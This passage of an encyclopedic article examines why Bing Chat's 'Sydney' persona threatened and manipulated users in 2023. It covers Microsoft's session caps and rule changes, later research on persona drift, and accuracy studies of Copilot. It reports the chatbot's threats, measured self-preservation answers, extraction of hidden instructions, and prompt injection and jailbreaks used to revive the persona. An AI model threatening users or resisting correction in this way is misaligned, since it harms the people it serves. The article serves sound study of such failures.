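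In written testimony to a US Senate subcommittee on 26 July 2023, Stuart Russell, a computer scientist at the University of California, Berkeley, cited Roose's exchange with Sydney in arguing for stronger regulation of AI. By then Bing Chat had been open without a waiting list for almost three months.

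## Explanations of the chatbot's behaviour and the evidence for them

Neither Microsoft nor OpenAI has published how they trained the model that ran Bing Chat in February 2023. Explanations of Sydney therefore rest on remarks by Microsoft staff, the hidden instructions that users extracted, and the conversations themselves. Five explanations have circulated, and more than one may be correct. They differ in where they predict trouble:

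| Explanation | Where hostile or strange replies should appear | Should the November 2022 test in India show them? |
|---|---|---|
| Long chats confuse the model, and it copies the user's tone | Late in long chats, and with rude users | Yes, in long or angry chats |
| Bing's model had weaker fine-tuning than ChatGPT | In any chat that strays from ordinary search questions | Yes, if the model there was also weakly tuned |
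| Hidden instructions and text prediction produced a character | When users ask about its rules, name or nature | Yes, if it had similar instructions |
| Web search fed the chatbot news about itself | After people began writing about it online | No |
| The name and manner came from older chat data | In early versions as well as late ones | Yes |

### Long sessions and the user's tone

In its 15 February review of the first week, Microsoft wrote that very long chats could confuse the model about which question it was answering, and that the model sometimes copied users' tone. Two days later, when it limited the length of conversations, Microsoft reported that about 1% of chats had 50 or more messages.

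Mikhail Parakhin, the executive responsible for Bing, gave a more specific explanation on Twitter. He described a "tagging issue" in long conversations that made the model mix up who had said what. He wrote that it then "starts predicting what user would say next instead of replying", so if the user had been rude, the model produced more rudeness in the chatbot's voice. He said a refresh would solve the problem. He also described people changing the subject while the model tried to continue with the old one.

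That account fits the end of Kevin Roose's conversation. The chatbot helped him choose a rake and then went back to declaring its love, which by then filled much of the text it was continuing. The account also helps explain why Microsoft missed the problem. Parakhin wrote that most usage lasted one to three turns and that his team had only recently discovered the drift in long chats. Microsoft did set the chatbot up to attack itself, but Parakhin said it was less creative than real users and "very nice by default", so it would have started few arguments.

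The long-chat explanation fits short conversations such as Marvin von Hagen's less well. Copying the user's tone doesn't explain everything either, since the user who asked about the Avatar film was mostly polite and Roose never told the chatbot that he loved it. Long chats may have made bad replies more frequent and harder to escape, but something else must have caused them, because ChatGPT also continued text over long conversations and rarely threatened anyone.

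Microsoft introduced a new tagging system that, according to gHacks' *Microsoft reveals how it integrated OpenAI's GPT model into Bing*, it hoped would end the outbursts, so it evidently believed at least part of its own explanation.

### Weaker fine-tuning than ChatGPT's

The contrast with ChatGPT puzzled people who followed AI closely. Gary Marcus, in an essay that Communications of the ACM republished, called the two systems close siblings and asked why Bing Chat misbehaved so much more easily. Evan Hubinger posted *Bing Chat is blatantly, aggressively misaligned* (2023) on LessWrong, a forum where many AI safety researchers write. He collected screenshots and wrote that he was surprised at how bad the fine-tuning seemed to be.

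Hubinger also raised what he called a scary hypothesis, that failures of this kind might be harder to remove from more capable models. Bing's model was reportedly more powerful than ChatGPT's. He cited *Discovering Language Model Behaviors with Model-Written Evaluations*, a paper he had worked on at Anthropic. One commenter summarised its finding that the larger models, with 22 and 52 billion parameters, picked answers expressing a wish for self-preservation about 60% of the time even before any training on human ratings, compared with 50% for random guessing.

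A gap of ten percentage points on multiple-choice questions does little to explain why Bing threatened a student. Another commenter noted that the result held only for models simulating an "assistant" character, though Bing was simulating one. A stronger objection came a month later, when OpenAI released GPT-4, a further-trained version of the same model. It did not become known for insulting people, so the model's size may have made good behaviour harder to achieve but did not make it impossible.

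The most influential alternative came from Gwern, a pseudonymous writer on AI, in a comment under Hubinger's post. Gwern proposed that Sydney was a GPT-4 model that Microsoft had hurriedly tuned on sample dialogues, without the training on human ratings that had shaped ChatGPT. Gwern argued that the companies were allies that shared as little as they could, so OpenAI might have handed over a model without the user ratings it had collected or the software for using them. Microsoft was also short of time, with only 69 days between the launches of ChatGPT and the new Bing.

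Fine-tuning on sample dialogues is easier than training on human ratings, which developers often have trouble keeping stable. Gwern reasoned that a team with a hard deadline would choose the easier method.

The choice matters because of a known weakness in training by imitation. Sample dialogues show a model what good conversations look like, but they contain few examples of recovering from a bad one. Suppose that the chatbot writes its first bad reply with probability ε at each turn, and that once it has done so it never recovers. Over a conversation of T turns, the expected number of bad replies is roughly

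ε × T(T + 1) / 2

as long as εT is small. If it recovered immediately after each bad reply, the number would be only εT. Take ε as one in a thousand. A chatbot that never recovers writes about 0.015 bad replies in a five-turn chat and about 1.3 in a 50-turn chat, more than 80 times as many. A chatbot that recovers at once writes 0.005 and 0.05, only ten times as many. The figures are invented, and real chatbots fall somewhere between. But they show that weak fine-tuning also predicts worse behaviour in long chats, so the fact that long chats went badly does not by itself favour Microsoft's account.

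Gwern noted that ChatGPT tended to return to its usual manner after an odd exchange, while Sydney grew steadily stranger. Sydney also repeated itself heavily, which is common in models with little fine-tuning and which human raters would normally mark down.

The evidence from Microsoft's staff is suggestive at best. At the launch event Sarah Bird, who led responsible AI engineering for these models, said the company was partnering with OpenAI "to improve the model behavior through fine-tuning". She then described simulated conversations and automatic labelling in detail but did not mention human ratings. Gwern considered the omission significant. But a launch presentation may leave out technical details, and many practitioners use "fine-tuning" to include training on ratings, as another commenter pointed out.

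On 1 March 2023 Parakhin explained that a new control for choosing the chatbot's style worked through several changes, including "differently fine-tuned and RLHFed models". At least some Bing models had therefore been trained with reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF) by then. Gwern took the remark as a hint that earlier models had not, but Parakhin did not say so.

The strongest support is OpenAI's reported warning to Microsoft that this version of GPT-4 had not had more training, which Gwern regarded as confirmation. The warning supports the general idea, since OpenAI apparently thought the model unfinished and expected bizarre replies, but it doesn't establish that the model had no training on human ratings, because "more training" could mean another round of it. The Wall Street Journal article that revealed the warning also reported that a few Microsoft teams had access to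 OpenAI's code and model weights, so the two companies shared somewhat more with each other than Gwern had supposed.

Gwern first guessed that the model was GPT-4, but after an anonymous tip that it was not, considered that it might be an older model with extra training. Microsoft's announcement in March confirmed the original guess. Gwern then suggested that OpenAI had given Microsoft a snapshot from partway through training. This would fit Brad Smith's statement that Microsoft saw the technology early in the summer of 2022, before training ended in August. No one at either company has confirmed the suggestion, and Microsoft could have replaced an early copy with a later one before the launch.

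A simpler possibility is that Microsoft did train the model on ratings but aimed for a livelier personality. Jordi Ribas, Microsoft's head of search, said in the Associated Press's *AI Search Engines Can Now Chat With Us, but Glitches Abound* (2023) that some personality and warmth made the chatbot more engaging, and that it was important to make clear it was still a search engine. A commenter on LessWrong suggested that Microsoft had made a bad choice of character. Another thought that rewarding heavy use of emojis might have been enough to cause the behaviour, because the model would then imitate the sort of person who writes that way.

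Sydney's readiness to disagree is weak evidence that its fine-tuning did not include human ratings. A commenter who tested OpenAI's publicly available models found that some of those trained on human ratings flattered users' opinions, while those without fine-tuning did not. Sydney notably did not flatter users, at least after an argument had started. It is fairly safe to conclude that Bing's fine-tuning was worse than ChatGPT's, but whether it included human ratings remains uncertain.

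### A character built from instructions and prediction

Weak fine-tuning explains why nothing stopped the bad replies, but not why they had a recognisable personality that was secretive, easily hurt and quick to accuse.

One explanation is that the hidden instructions described a character and the model filled in the rest. The instructions told the model that it was a chat mode with an internal name it must not disclose and rules that were confidential and permanent. Characters who guard secrets are common in stories, and they usually react badly when a stranger pries. A model that predicts likely text could have continued the scene with suspicion and threats, although nobody had instructed it to threaten anyone. Holden Karnofsky reached a similar view in *What does Bing Chat tell us about AI risk*, a post on his blog Cold Takes. He guessed that the chatbot was acting out a kind of story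 it had seen before and had not developed goals of its own.

The Associated Press saw how closely the instructions shaped the chatbot's replies. During a conversation about language models, the chatbot volunteered that Microsoft had a chatbot called Sydney. When asked further, it denied this, then wrote that "Sydney does not reveal the name 'Sydney' to the user", which seems to be one of its rules nearly word for word. Commenters also noticed that when it refused to disclose its rules, it called them "confidential and permanent" even when the question had nothing to do with permanence. A commenter who had repeatedly extracted the rules reported that they changed when Microsoft updated Bing, which suggests that the rules were part of the model's input rather than learned in training.

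People have disputed how reliable the leaked rules are as evidence. Gwern called the leaked text largely invented because parts of it referred to abilities the chatbot could not have had. Parakhin hinted that the leaks were incomplete, saying the real prompt would include sample exchanges. But Microsoft had confirmed to The Verge that the instructions were genuine, and the commenter later extracted a sample conversation with someone labelled "Human A". Most likely, the leaks were real but incomplete, and the model made up some details.

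If the character explanation is right, questions about rules and identity should cause more trouble than questions about hotels, and this is broadly what happened. Von Hagen had published the rules. Matt O'Brien asked about the chatbot's mistakes and whether Microsoft should shut it down, and Roose asked about its hidden self. The Avatar argument is harder to explain this way because it was about a date. One commenter argued that even there the chatbot behaved like an insecure person who had been contradicted, and that most of the published prompts would have irritated a human too.

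ChatGPT also had instructions and predicted text, so this explanation is incomplete without the one about fine-tuning. Fine-tuning determines which character appears by default and how consistently the model keeps to it. With less fine-tuning, a few lines of instruction and a provocative question would have had more influence on the model's behaviour.

One commenter under Hubinger's post argued that a model which writes "I'm thinking about ways to kill you" need not contain any computation about killing anyone. Others replied that nobody had a reliable way to tell empty words from planning. They added that the distinction would matter less once developers connected models to tools, because a system that acts on its own text could carry out a threat it had written in character. Karnofsky also acknowledged that acting out a story could be dangerous.

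### Search results about itself

Unlike ChatGPT, Bing Chat could retrieve what people were writing about it. Von Hagen's case shows the effect most clearly, because without search results about his posts, the chatbot would not have produced its complaints about them.

Gwern described a feedback loop in which a user publishes a strange conversation, Bing indexes it within hours, and the model's input then includes a description of Sydney behaving strangely when the next user asks about Sydney. The model continues in keeping with that description, and the new conversation goes online too. Gwern later reported that users' screenshots showed Bing retrieving the LessWrong discussion, and warned people who wanted to test theories about Sydney not to trust anything Sydney wrote about itself after 16 February.

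A Reddit user said that Bing became hostile when shown an Ars Technica article about attacks on the chatbot's instructions. Ars Technica staff then tried it and got similar replies, in which the chatbot disputed the article's accuracy. Because the testers chose to show Bing the article, this is better evidence of cause than a conversation that merely happened after the news coverage.

Search results cannot be the original source of the hostile character, however. Deepa Gupta met a hostile "Sidney" in India in November 2022, when there was almost nothing about it online. The Avatar argument, which was about the film's release date, took place on 12 February, before most of the coverage. Roose's conversation began with questions about the chatbot's character, and neither the shadow self nor the declarations of love depended on a news report. The loop between news coverage and search results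 probably strengthened a character that already existed and directed its hostility at particular people. It would also have made the chatbot's behaviour worse over a week without any change by Microsoft. Laboratory tests could not show this hazard because the stories did not yet exist.

### Chat data from before GPT-4

Parakhin described Sydney's history as "all gradual iterations". The first version ran on Turing-Megatron, a large language model built by Microsoft and Nvidia, and the February version ran on the best model OpenAI had produced. Ribas told the Associated Press that there had not been enough time to erase the name Sydney before the launch, but that references to it would soon disappear.

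His remark is odd if the name existed only in the instructions, which an engineer can edit in minutes. It makes more sense if the model had learned the name through fine-tuning. Gwern inferred this and suggested that Microsoft had put the new model into old tooling and reused dialogues from its earlier chatbots. If so, the model may have picked up its manner along with the name. Microsoft had run chatbots for years, including Xiaoice, a popular companion bot in China, and so had a large stock of small talk and emojis.

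Copies of the instructions that users extracted gave a fixed date in 2022, which may be another leftover. Gwern thought the model had absorbed it from its fine-tuning examples. This could have contributed to the argument about Avatar, but GPT-4's training data ended before the film came out, which would also have made 2022 seem like the present.

The complaint from India is the best evidence that the chatbot's behaviour came from inherited data, but only if an older model answered Gupta, and nobody outside Microsoft knows whether one did. If GPT-4 answered instead, using the same model is enough to explain the resemblance to the later Sydney.

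Gwern also speculated that the name "Sydney" affected the chatbot's behaviour, since it might suggest a young woman in a high-school film and so make the chatbot passive-aggressive. This is the weakest of the proposed explanations. A developer could test it by changing only the name, but nobody has published such a test on Bing's model.

### What researchers measured in 2025 and 2026

Researchers outside Microsoft cannot rerun the original model, but they have since measured how other models change over a conversation and how a model represents a personality internally. These measurements give some indication of what caused the chatbot's behaviour in 2023.

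In 2025 Philippe Laban and colleagues at Microsoft Research and Salesforce published *LLMs Get Lost In Multi-Turn Conversation*. They split the instructions for tasks such as writing code, solving arithmetic problems and querying databases into pieces, and a simulated user revealed one piece per turn. They ran more than 200,000 conversations with 15 models, and performance was on average 39% lower than when a model received the whole instruction at once. When they put all the pieces into a single message as a control, the models did nearly as well as with the original instruction, so the loss came from spreading the request over several turns rather than from the wording of the pieces.

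The team repeated each task to separate two kinds of loss. Aptitude was a model's score on a good run, at the 90th percentile, and unreliability was the gap between that score and its 10th-percentile score. Aptitude fell by only about 15%, but unreliability more than doubled. Models tended to guess too early and then build on their own wrong guesses.

The experiment supports Microsoft's claim that conversations can confuse a model, and the idea that a model which goes wrong has trouble recovering. It does not support Microsoft's threshold of 15 questions, since the loss appeared in conversations of only two turns. The tasks had correct answers, so the experiment measured mistakes and not hostility.

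In 2024 Kenneth Li and colleagues gave two chatbots different personalities through system prompts, had them talk to each other, and checked at intervals whether each still followed its prompt. Both models they tested, Llama 2 Chat 70B and GPT-3.5, drifted significantly from their prompts within eight rounds. Bing's hidden instructions, or metaprompt, would have lost influence in a similar way, which makes long chats more dangerous if those instructions are restraining an unruly character.

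Other studies looked inside the models. As a language model processes text, it represents each token as a long list of numbers, called activations. Runjin Chen and colleagues, in the 2025 paper *Persona Vectors*, worked with two small open models, Qwen 2.5 7B and Llama 3.1 8B. They prompted each model to display a trait, such as malice, and then to display its opposite. Subtracting one set of average activations from the other gave a direction for the trait:

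v = average activation with the trait − average activation without it

The researchers could then make the model more malicious by adding a multiple of v to the activations, or less malicious by subtracting it. They also measured how far the activations already lay along v. When they varied the prompts, this measurement, taken just before a reply, correlated at 0.75 to 0.83 with how strongly the reply showed the trait. When they fine-tuned the models on various datasets, the shift in activations along v correlated at 0.76 to 0.97 with the change in behaviour. Some datasets made a model more malicious even though they contained nothing malicious, only wrong answers to mathematics problems.

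These results strengthen the explanations based on fine-tuning and on older chat data. Training examples that look harmless can change a model's personality in ways the developer did not intend, so Microsoft's sample dialogues could have produced a chatbot that made threats even if they contained none. The correlations with prompts also show how instructions and earlier messages can move a model towards a trait before it starts to respond.

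*The Assistant Axis*, which Christina Lu and colleagues published in January 2026, is the research that most closely matches Sydney's case. They had three open models (Gemma 2 27B, Qwen 3 32B and Llama 3.3 70B) play 275 characters and recorded the activations for each. The characters differed mainly in how much they resembled a helpful assistant, with consultants and analysts at one end of this axis and ghosts and other fantastical figures at the other. A similar axis existed in models that had not been fine-tuned, so the characters came from ordinary text, and fine-tuning moved the model towards the assistant end.

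The researchers then simulated long conversations on different subjects. The models stayed near the assistant end throughout coding conversations, but moved steadily away from it in conversations that resembled therapy and in philosophical ones about the nature of AI. The user's latest message predicted much of where the next reply would fall on the axis. Messages that asked the model to reflect on itself or disclosed strong emotion moved it especially far from the assistant end, while practical requests brought it back. When the researchers kept the activations within their normal range on the axis, harmful replies to attempts to manipulate the persona fell by about half or more, with little loss on tests of ability.

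Roose's conversation follows this pattern closely. The chatbot drifted from its role when he asked about its hidden self, answered competently about rakes, and then drifted again. The result also accounts for von Hagen's short exchange, because a single message about rules and survival can move a model far from its role. It favours the explanation based on character over Microsoft's emphasis on length. A two-turn conversation about the chatbot's identity might have gone wrong even though a 50-turn conversation about spreadsheets would probably have gone fine. Length matters mainly because it gives the user more chances to raise such subjects and the model more of its own odd replies to continue.

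None of these teams tested Bing's model, which was much larger than most of theirs and which neither company has released. The open models had also probably been fine-tuned more carefully than Bing's, so they drifted less dramatically. The experiments provide no evidence that the name mattered, and they did not test a chatbot that reads news about itself.

### Sydney in later models' training text

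In February 2023 Gwern predicted that the Sydney persona would persist despite Microsoft's fixes. Developers train new models on text from the web, which now contained transcripts, news stories and arguments about Sydney. Future models would therefore learn the persona the way they learn about politicians or fictional characters, and the right prompt could bring it back.

On 2 August 2024, a Twitter user called xlr8harder posted a convincing rant about Kevin Roose in Sydney's style, generated by the base version of Llama 3.1 405B, Meta's largest open model at the time. The base version predicts text and has had no fine-tuning as an assistant. Roose then investigated why several chatbots seemed to describe him unfavourably, and wrote in The New York Times about his attempts to improve what they said about him.

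The demonstration shows that Llama could recreate the character from public text, without Microsoft's instructions, dialogues or search engine. This supports the general mechanism behind the character explanation, but it provides little evidence about how Sydney originated, since Llama could learn from the 2023 transcripts and GPT-4 could not. The rant is also no evidence that assistants built on base models will behave like Sydney with ordinary users, because a base model can imitate any well-documented speaker. Developers fine-tune assistants largely to prevent such behaviour.

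About a year and a half after the launch, Gwern wrote that Sydney-like personalities were still appearing in newer models, including Anthropic's Claude 3 Opus and Microsoft's Copilot, but called both only "possibly" downstream of the Sydney chats. Copilot is a poor test of this link because it was Bing Chat renamed and may still have been using a descendant of the original model. Claude's threats could have come from the Sydney transcripts or from much older fiction about resentful machines. To separate the two, a developer would have to train otherwise identical models with and without the Sydney material, and nobody has published that experiment.

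In *OpenAI #16*, a commentary on The New Yorker's 2026 investigation, the blogger Zvi Mowshowitz wrote that the unapproved test in India had lasting consequences because it embedded the concept of Sydney in training data. He gave no evidence, and the test probably came too late to affect GPT-4's main training, which had finished in August 2022. Microsoft could have used the Indian conversations for fine-tuning, but it has not said that it did. The only known public trace of the test from that time is a support thread that almost nobody read until February 2023. Transcripts and news stories from the American launch are far more numerous, so later models probably learned about Sydney mostly from those.

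## Microsoft's repairs and what independent tests found

Microsoft made its first repair on 17 February 2023, before anyone outside the company had worked out why Sydney behaved as it did. It capped each session at five turns and each user at 50 turns a day. When a session reached the limit, Bing prompted the user to start a new topic, and the user could click a broom icon to clear the old conversation from the model's input.

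Microsoft did not say how many conversations the cap would cut short, only that the "vast majority" of users found their answers within five turns. It also reported that about 1% of chats had 50 or more messages. The share that ran past the five-turn cap must have been higher, because 50 messages make 25 turns even if Microsoft counted both sides.

### How the cap loosened

Users asked for longer chats at once, and Microsoft raised the limit within four days. Microsoft's *The new Bing and Edge*, the post announcing the change, blamed "a handful of cases" for the original cap and promised to bring longer chats back. The later steps came quickly:

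| Date in 2023 | Turns per session | Turns per day |
|---|---|---|
| Before 17 February | No limit | No limit |
| 17 February | 5 | 50 |
| 21 February | 6 | 60 |
| 24 February | 6 | 100 |
| Early March | 8, then briefly 6 again | 100 |
| 8 March | 10 | 120 |
| Mid-March | 15 | 150 |
| Late March | 20 | 200 |
| 1 June | 30 | 300 |

Executives announced several of these steps on Twitter. Yusuf Mehdi wrote on 8 March that steady progress on quality had given the company confidence to expand the testing, according to Digital Trends (2023). He also announced the move to 15 turns, which Windows Central's *Bing Chat now supports 15 chats per session and 150 per day* reported. Neowin's *Bing Chat expands to 300 daily turns and 30 in-session turns* (2023) dated the next step, a test of 20 turns, to mid-March, but Tech Newsday's *Microsoft increases Bing Chat’s session limit* (2023) reported it on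 31 March.

Microsoft originally said the trouble occurred in sessions of 15 or more questions. By mid-March the cap allowed sessions of that length, and by June it allowed twice as many turns. According to Microsoft's *Bing Preview Release Notes*, the June change also applied to old conversations, so users could continue ones that had hit an earlier limit. From then on, the cap could not have been the main safeguard against a repeat of the Sydney behavior. No second wave of stories like Kevin Roose's followed that spring, which suggests that Microsoft's less visible changes to the model and its instructions were mainly responsible for the improvement. Microsoft did not publish the measurements that persuaded it to relax the limit.

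### What a turn cap does and does not fix

A cap works by clearing the chatbot's earlier odd replies from the model's input, so they can no longer influence later ones.

Take again the imaginary chatbot that goes wrong once in a thousand turns and never recovers within a chat. Someone who wants 50 turns can take them in one long chat or in ten chats of five. The chance of meeting at least one bad reply is the same either way:

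1 − 0.999⁵⁰ ≈ 0.05

The expected number of bad replies, however, falls from about 1.3 in the long chat to about 0.15 across the ten short ones. If the risk at each turn rises as a chat goes on, the cap helps more. Either way, it mostly keeps a bad conversation from getting worse. It would have prevented most of Roose's two-hour chat but done little for Marvin von Hagen, the student whom Bing threatened in what was probably its first reply.

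The daily limit of 50 turns is harder to explain, because Microsoft gave no separate reason for it and it does nothing about long chats. The model starts each session with cleared input, so it is no more confused in its tenth session than in its first. The limit may have been meant to reduce Microsoft's computing costs or each user's exposure.

A cap also doesn't prevent false facts, which can appear in the first answer. Tangermann reported in *Microsoft Has “Lobotomized” Its Rebellious Bing AI* that Futurism asked the restricted chatbot whether the James Webb Space Telescope had taken the first picture of an exoplanet, a planet outside the solar system, and Bing answered that it had. The same mistake had embarrassed Google two weeks earlier, and by then any search for the subject would have turned up articles correcting it.

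### Complaints from users

Many of the early testers were angry. Jacob Aron, the news editor of New Scientist, wrote that Microsoft had restricted Bing "to the point of being useless", according to Tangermann. A software developer complained that five turns were too few to work through a complicated coding problem. Others on Reddit found that the answers had become much shorter, even when they asked for detail. One wrote that Microsoft had "lobotomized her", and people continued to use that word.

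Windows Latest (2023) called the chatbot "very dumbed down" after tests on 21 February. It could no longer write questionnaires in a format that suited Google Forms, although this feature had no obvious connection to the chatbot's threats or declarations of love.

People who complain on a Bing forum are heavier users than most, so Microsoft's claim about the vast majority may well have been true. But the developer's complaint was reasonable, because the cap treated a long conversation about code the same as one about the chatbot's hidden self. The 2026 experiments on open models suggest that long conversations about code were fairly safe. Other complaints were about shorter answers and refusals, which came from changes other than the cap that Microsoft did not list.

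### Refusals and a new set of instructions

Bing also began to end conversations on certain subjects. On 22 February a Bloomberg reporter thanked the chatbot for being cheerful, then clicked on one of the follow-up questions it suggested, "How do you feel about being a search engine?" Bing replied that it preferred not to continue the conversation, then answered her next message with blanks. When she asked whether she could call it Sydney, it wrote, "This conversation is over. Goodbye." Bloomberg's *Microsoft Bing AI Ends Chat When Prompted About ‘Feelings’* (2023) quoted a Microsoft spokesperson who confirmed several updates to the service without describing them.

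Microsoft did not publish the revised system prompt. Copies that circulated later included instructions to refuse to discuss "life, existence or sentience" and to end the conversation when the chatbot disagreed with the user. These rules match what testers saw and target the two situations that had gone worst in February, which were questions about the chatbot's nature and arguments over facts.

Because the rules make Bing end the conversation during a disagreement, it cannot correct its mistakes. Aron complained that he could not correct something he knew to be false. The new rules would have spared the user in the Avatar argument the insults, but Bing could still have told him that the film was not out yet.

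In release notes from early March, Microsoft acknowledged that some of the restrictions had gone too far and said it had improved behaviours that "unnecessarily constrained responses or made them appear defensive or adversarial". It also added a counter under each reply showing how many turns users had left.

### The choice of answer styles

Search Engine Roundtable reported that on 1 March users began to see a switch with three settings. Precise gave short answers close to the search results, Creative gave longer and chattier ones, and Balanced fell in between. Microsoft had been considering such a control since its review of the first week, before it imposed the cap.

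Mikhail Parakhin said that the version released with the switch would refuse less often and invent less. He explained, in remarks quoted by Willison, that these two aims conflict. An engineer can "clamp down on hallucinations" (invented claims), but the result is "super-boring" and answers "I don't know" all the time. The switch let users make part of that choice. This is a reasonable way to handle a difference in taste, though a user who picks Creative for its friendlier tone may not realise that it also invents more.

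Gizmodo's *‘Dance, Bing, Dance’* tested all three settings. Asked for its opinion of bears, Precise said it had no personal opinions, while Balanced and Creative called bears fascinating, and Creative added facts about the Chicago Bears. Asked for an essay on the Gettysburg Address, Precise wrote a short one and the other two offered only outlines, the opposite of what their names suggest. Creative also declined to write an essay promoting a racist conspiracy theory. When the reporter asked whether it was having an existential crisis, Bing closed the conversation.

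### The persona's return in 2024

Microsoft's repairs made Sydney harder to reach but did not remove it. In the spring of 2023, Cristiano Giardina built a website called Bring Sydney Back, which used prompt injection to revive the character for visitors.

In late February 2024, a year after the first episode, users again published conversations in which the chatbot, by then renamed Copilot, threatened them. Some replies encouraged suicide, and many readers recognised Sydney's tone. Microsoft said people had deliberately written prompts to get around its safety filters, and that the replies were "not something people will experience when using the service as intended".

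The distinction is partly fair. The Avatar user wanted a cinema listing, whereas the people in the 2024 conversations were mostly trying to produce something alarming. But prompts spread as jokes, and a person who copies one may be more vulnerable than the person who wrote it. Microsoft had also said its red teams test for attempts to defeat its safeguards, so it could not treat such attempts as outside its responsibility.

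On 6 August 2024 a Twitter user who followed the Sydney persona noticed that Microsoft had removed the Creative setting from Copilot Pro, the paid version. Enthusiasts believed this setting still ran a descendant of the original Bing model and treated its removal as the end of Sydney. Microsoft did not confirm the connection, and it could equally have been retiring an old and expensive model, as companies regularly do.

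### Independent tests of accuracy

Nelson Liu, Tianyi Zhang and Percy Liang of Stanford University tested the source links, one of the safeguards that Microsoft had advertised at the launch. Their paper, *Evaluating Verifiability in Generative Search Engines* (2023), covered Bing Chat and three competitors: NeevaAI, Perplexity and YouChat. They collected 1,450 queries, some from records of real Google searches and others from sources such as questions on Reddit. Human judges then examined the answers using two measures:

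citation recall = statements fully supported by their citations ÷ all statements that need support

citation precision = citations that support their statement ÷ all citations

Bing Chat's links fully supported 58.7% of its statements (recall), and 89.5% of the links supported the sentence they were attached to (precision). The averages for the four systems were 51.5% and 74.5%, and Bing's precision was the highest. A reader who had checked two or three good links would have had little reason to suspect that about four in ten of Bing's statements lacked full support.

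The judges also rated how useful each answer seemed, and across the four systems, those with more accurate citations received lower ratings. Liu and his colleagues suggested that accurate systems tended to copy or closely paraphrase their sources, which made their answers less helpful. That is roughly the trade-off Parakhin described, so thumbs-up ratings such as Microsoft's 71% are a poor guide to accuracy.

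The Stanford test measured whether sources supported an answer, so an answer that repeated a mistaken web page would have scored well. AlgorithmWatch, a research and campaigning group based in Berlin and Zurich, and AI Forensics, a European non-profit that investigates algorithms, checked the accuracy of Bing Chat's answers. From late August to early October 2023 they repeatedly asked it about three elections: the Swiss federal election and the state elections in Bavaria and Hesse. The questions, in German, French and English, covered candidates, polls, voting procedures and similar matters.

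About a third of the answers contained factual errors, including wrong election dates, outdated candidates and scandals that never happened. Bing often attributed false claims to news organisations that had reported the matter correctly, which is worse than giving no source because it makes the claims seem more credible. It avoided answering about 40% of the time. Refusing is safer than inventing a scandal, but Bing also withheld simple facts that voters needed, and it could answer a question one day and refuse it the next.

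In October, the two groups told Microsoft what they had found. When they tested again about a month later, they saw little improvement. Microsoft said it was working on the problems ahead of the 2024 elections and advised users to check the sources. The study covered three elections in two countries, so the one-third figure may not apply to other subjects. Elections are hard for any chatbot because candidates and polls change quickly, and there is less text about elections in small countries.

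### Copilot in 2025

In December 2024 the BBC put 100 questions about the news to Copilot, ChatGPT, Google's Gemini and Perplexity, and its journalists rated the answers. They found significant problems in 51% of the answers, according to results published in February 2025. Among answers that cited BBC material, 19% introduced factual errors such as wrong dates or numbers. By 2025 Copilot ran on newer OpenAI models, so these results describe a successor to Bing Chat.

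A month later Klaudia Jaźwińska and Aisvarya Chandrasekar of Columbia University's Tow Center for Digital Journalism published *AI Search Has A Citation Problem*. They ran 1,600 queries, each asking one of eight search chatbots to identify a news article's headline, publisher, date and web address from an excerpt. The chatbots got more than 60% wrong. Copilot declined more questions than it answered, while the others usually guessed.

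The European Broadcasting Union, an association of public broadcasters, then worked with the BBC on a larger version of the BBC's test. They published the results in October 2025 as *News Integrity in AI Assistants*. Journalists from 22 broadcasters in 18 countries, working in 14 languages, rated more than 3,000 answers from the same four assistants for accuracy, sourcing, context and the separation of fact from opinion. They found at least one significant problem in 45% of the answers. Sourcing was the most common weakness, with serious problems in 31% of answers, and 20% had major accuracy errors.

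Copilot had significant problems in 37% of its answers, close to ChatGPT and far below Gemini's 76%. Comparing this with the one-third figure from 2023 does not show whether the system had improved, because the broadcasters counted poor sourcing and missing context as well as errors. If an answer makes ten statements, and each has a 5% chance of a significant problem, about 40% of answers will contain at least one. A system can therefore have a rate like Copilot's even if most of its individual statements are right. The rate per answer matters more to a reader who wants to rely on the whole answer.

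The broadcasters had a stake in the results, because the assistants compete with them for readers and use their work. Journalists also knew which assistant had written each answer they were rating, unless their newsroom hid it. But they were well qualified to spot misquotations of their own reporting, and the Tow Center, which had less at stake, found the same weakness in sourcing. None of these studies tested long conversations or looked for hostility, so they provide little evidence about whether Microsoft had solved the problem it set out to fix in February 2023.

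### What regulators did

No regulator publicly opened a case over Bing Chat's insults and threats in February 2023. Italy's data protection authority blocked ChatGPT for several weeks that spring over privacy concerns, but it took no action against Bing.

The European Commission had a more suitable law, the Digital Services Act, which requires the largest online platforms and search engines to assess and reduce the risks they pose to society, including to elections. In April 2023 the Commission added Bing to the list of services with the strictest duties. Those duties took effect in late August, more than six months after the launch.

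On 14 March 2024 the European Commission asked Bing and seven other services how they were managing the risks of generative AI, including invented claims, the viral spread of deepfakes, and automated manipulation that could mislead voters. On 17 May, three weeks before the European Parliament elections, it sent Microsoft a legally binding request for internal documents and data that the company had not provided. The Commission named two features, Copilot in Bing and Microsoft's image generator, and said it suspected that Bing might have broken the law.

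Microsoft had until 27 May to answer. If it missed the deadline, it could have been fined up to 1% of its annual income or worldwide turnover, plus daily penalties of up to 5% of its average daily income. The request required Microsoft to supply evidence but did not establish that it had done anything wrong. The Commission did not publish Microsoft's answer. During 2024 it opened formal proceedings under the same law against several other companies, including Meta and TikTok, but none against Bing.

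## OpenAI's own release of GPT-4 in March 2023

OpenAI released GPT-4 on 14 March 2023, five weeks after Microsoft had put a version of the model into Bing. Subscribers to ChatGPT Plus, the paid version of OpenAI's chatbot, could use it, and developers could build on it. OpenAI published the *GPT-4 Technical Report* (2023) with the release and attached a system card, a document describing the model's risks and what OpenAI did about them. Together they are the most detailed public record of testing on the model itself, rather than on the Bing product. OpenAI did not disclose the model's size, its training data or the computing power used to train it, citing both competition and safety.

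### Seven months of testing

GPT-4 finished training in August 2022, and OpenAI repeatedly tested and revised it until the launch. It recruited more than 50 outside experts, in fields from chemistry and nuclear risk to law and healthcare, and gave them early versions to attack. Those versions would answer questions about killing people cheaply or laundering money without getting caught. OpenAI used the experts' findings to train later versions to refuse such questions.

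The experts also compared GPT-4 with ordinary search engines on questions about nuclear, chemical and biological weapons. In some cases GPT-4 saved them several hours of research without loss of accuracy. But many of its answers were too vague or impractical to use, and the experts could not get it to design new biochemical substances. OpenAI added that someone with bad intentions might gain more by combining GPT-4 with internet browsing. Bing Chat, which combined the two, had been in public use for five weeks when OpenAI published this warning.

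OpenAI acknowledged that most of the testers had ties to English-speaking Western countries such as the United States, Canada and Britain, and that it had built and tested its safeguards mainly in English. These limits would have mattered for a test in India, although the one well-known complaint from there concerned a conversation in English.

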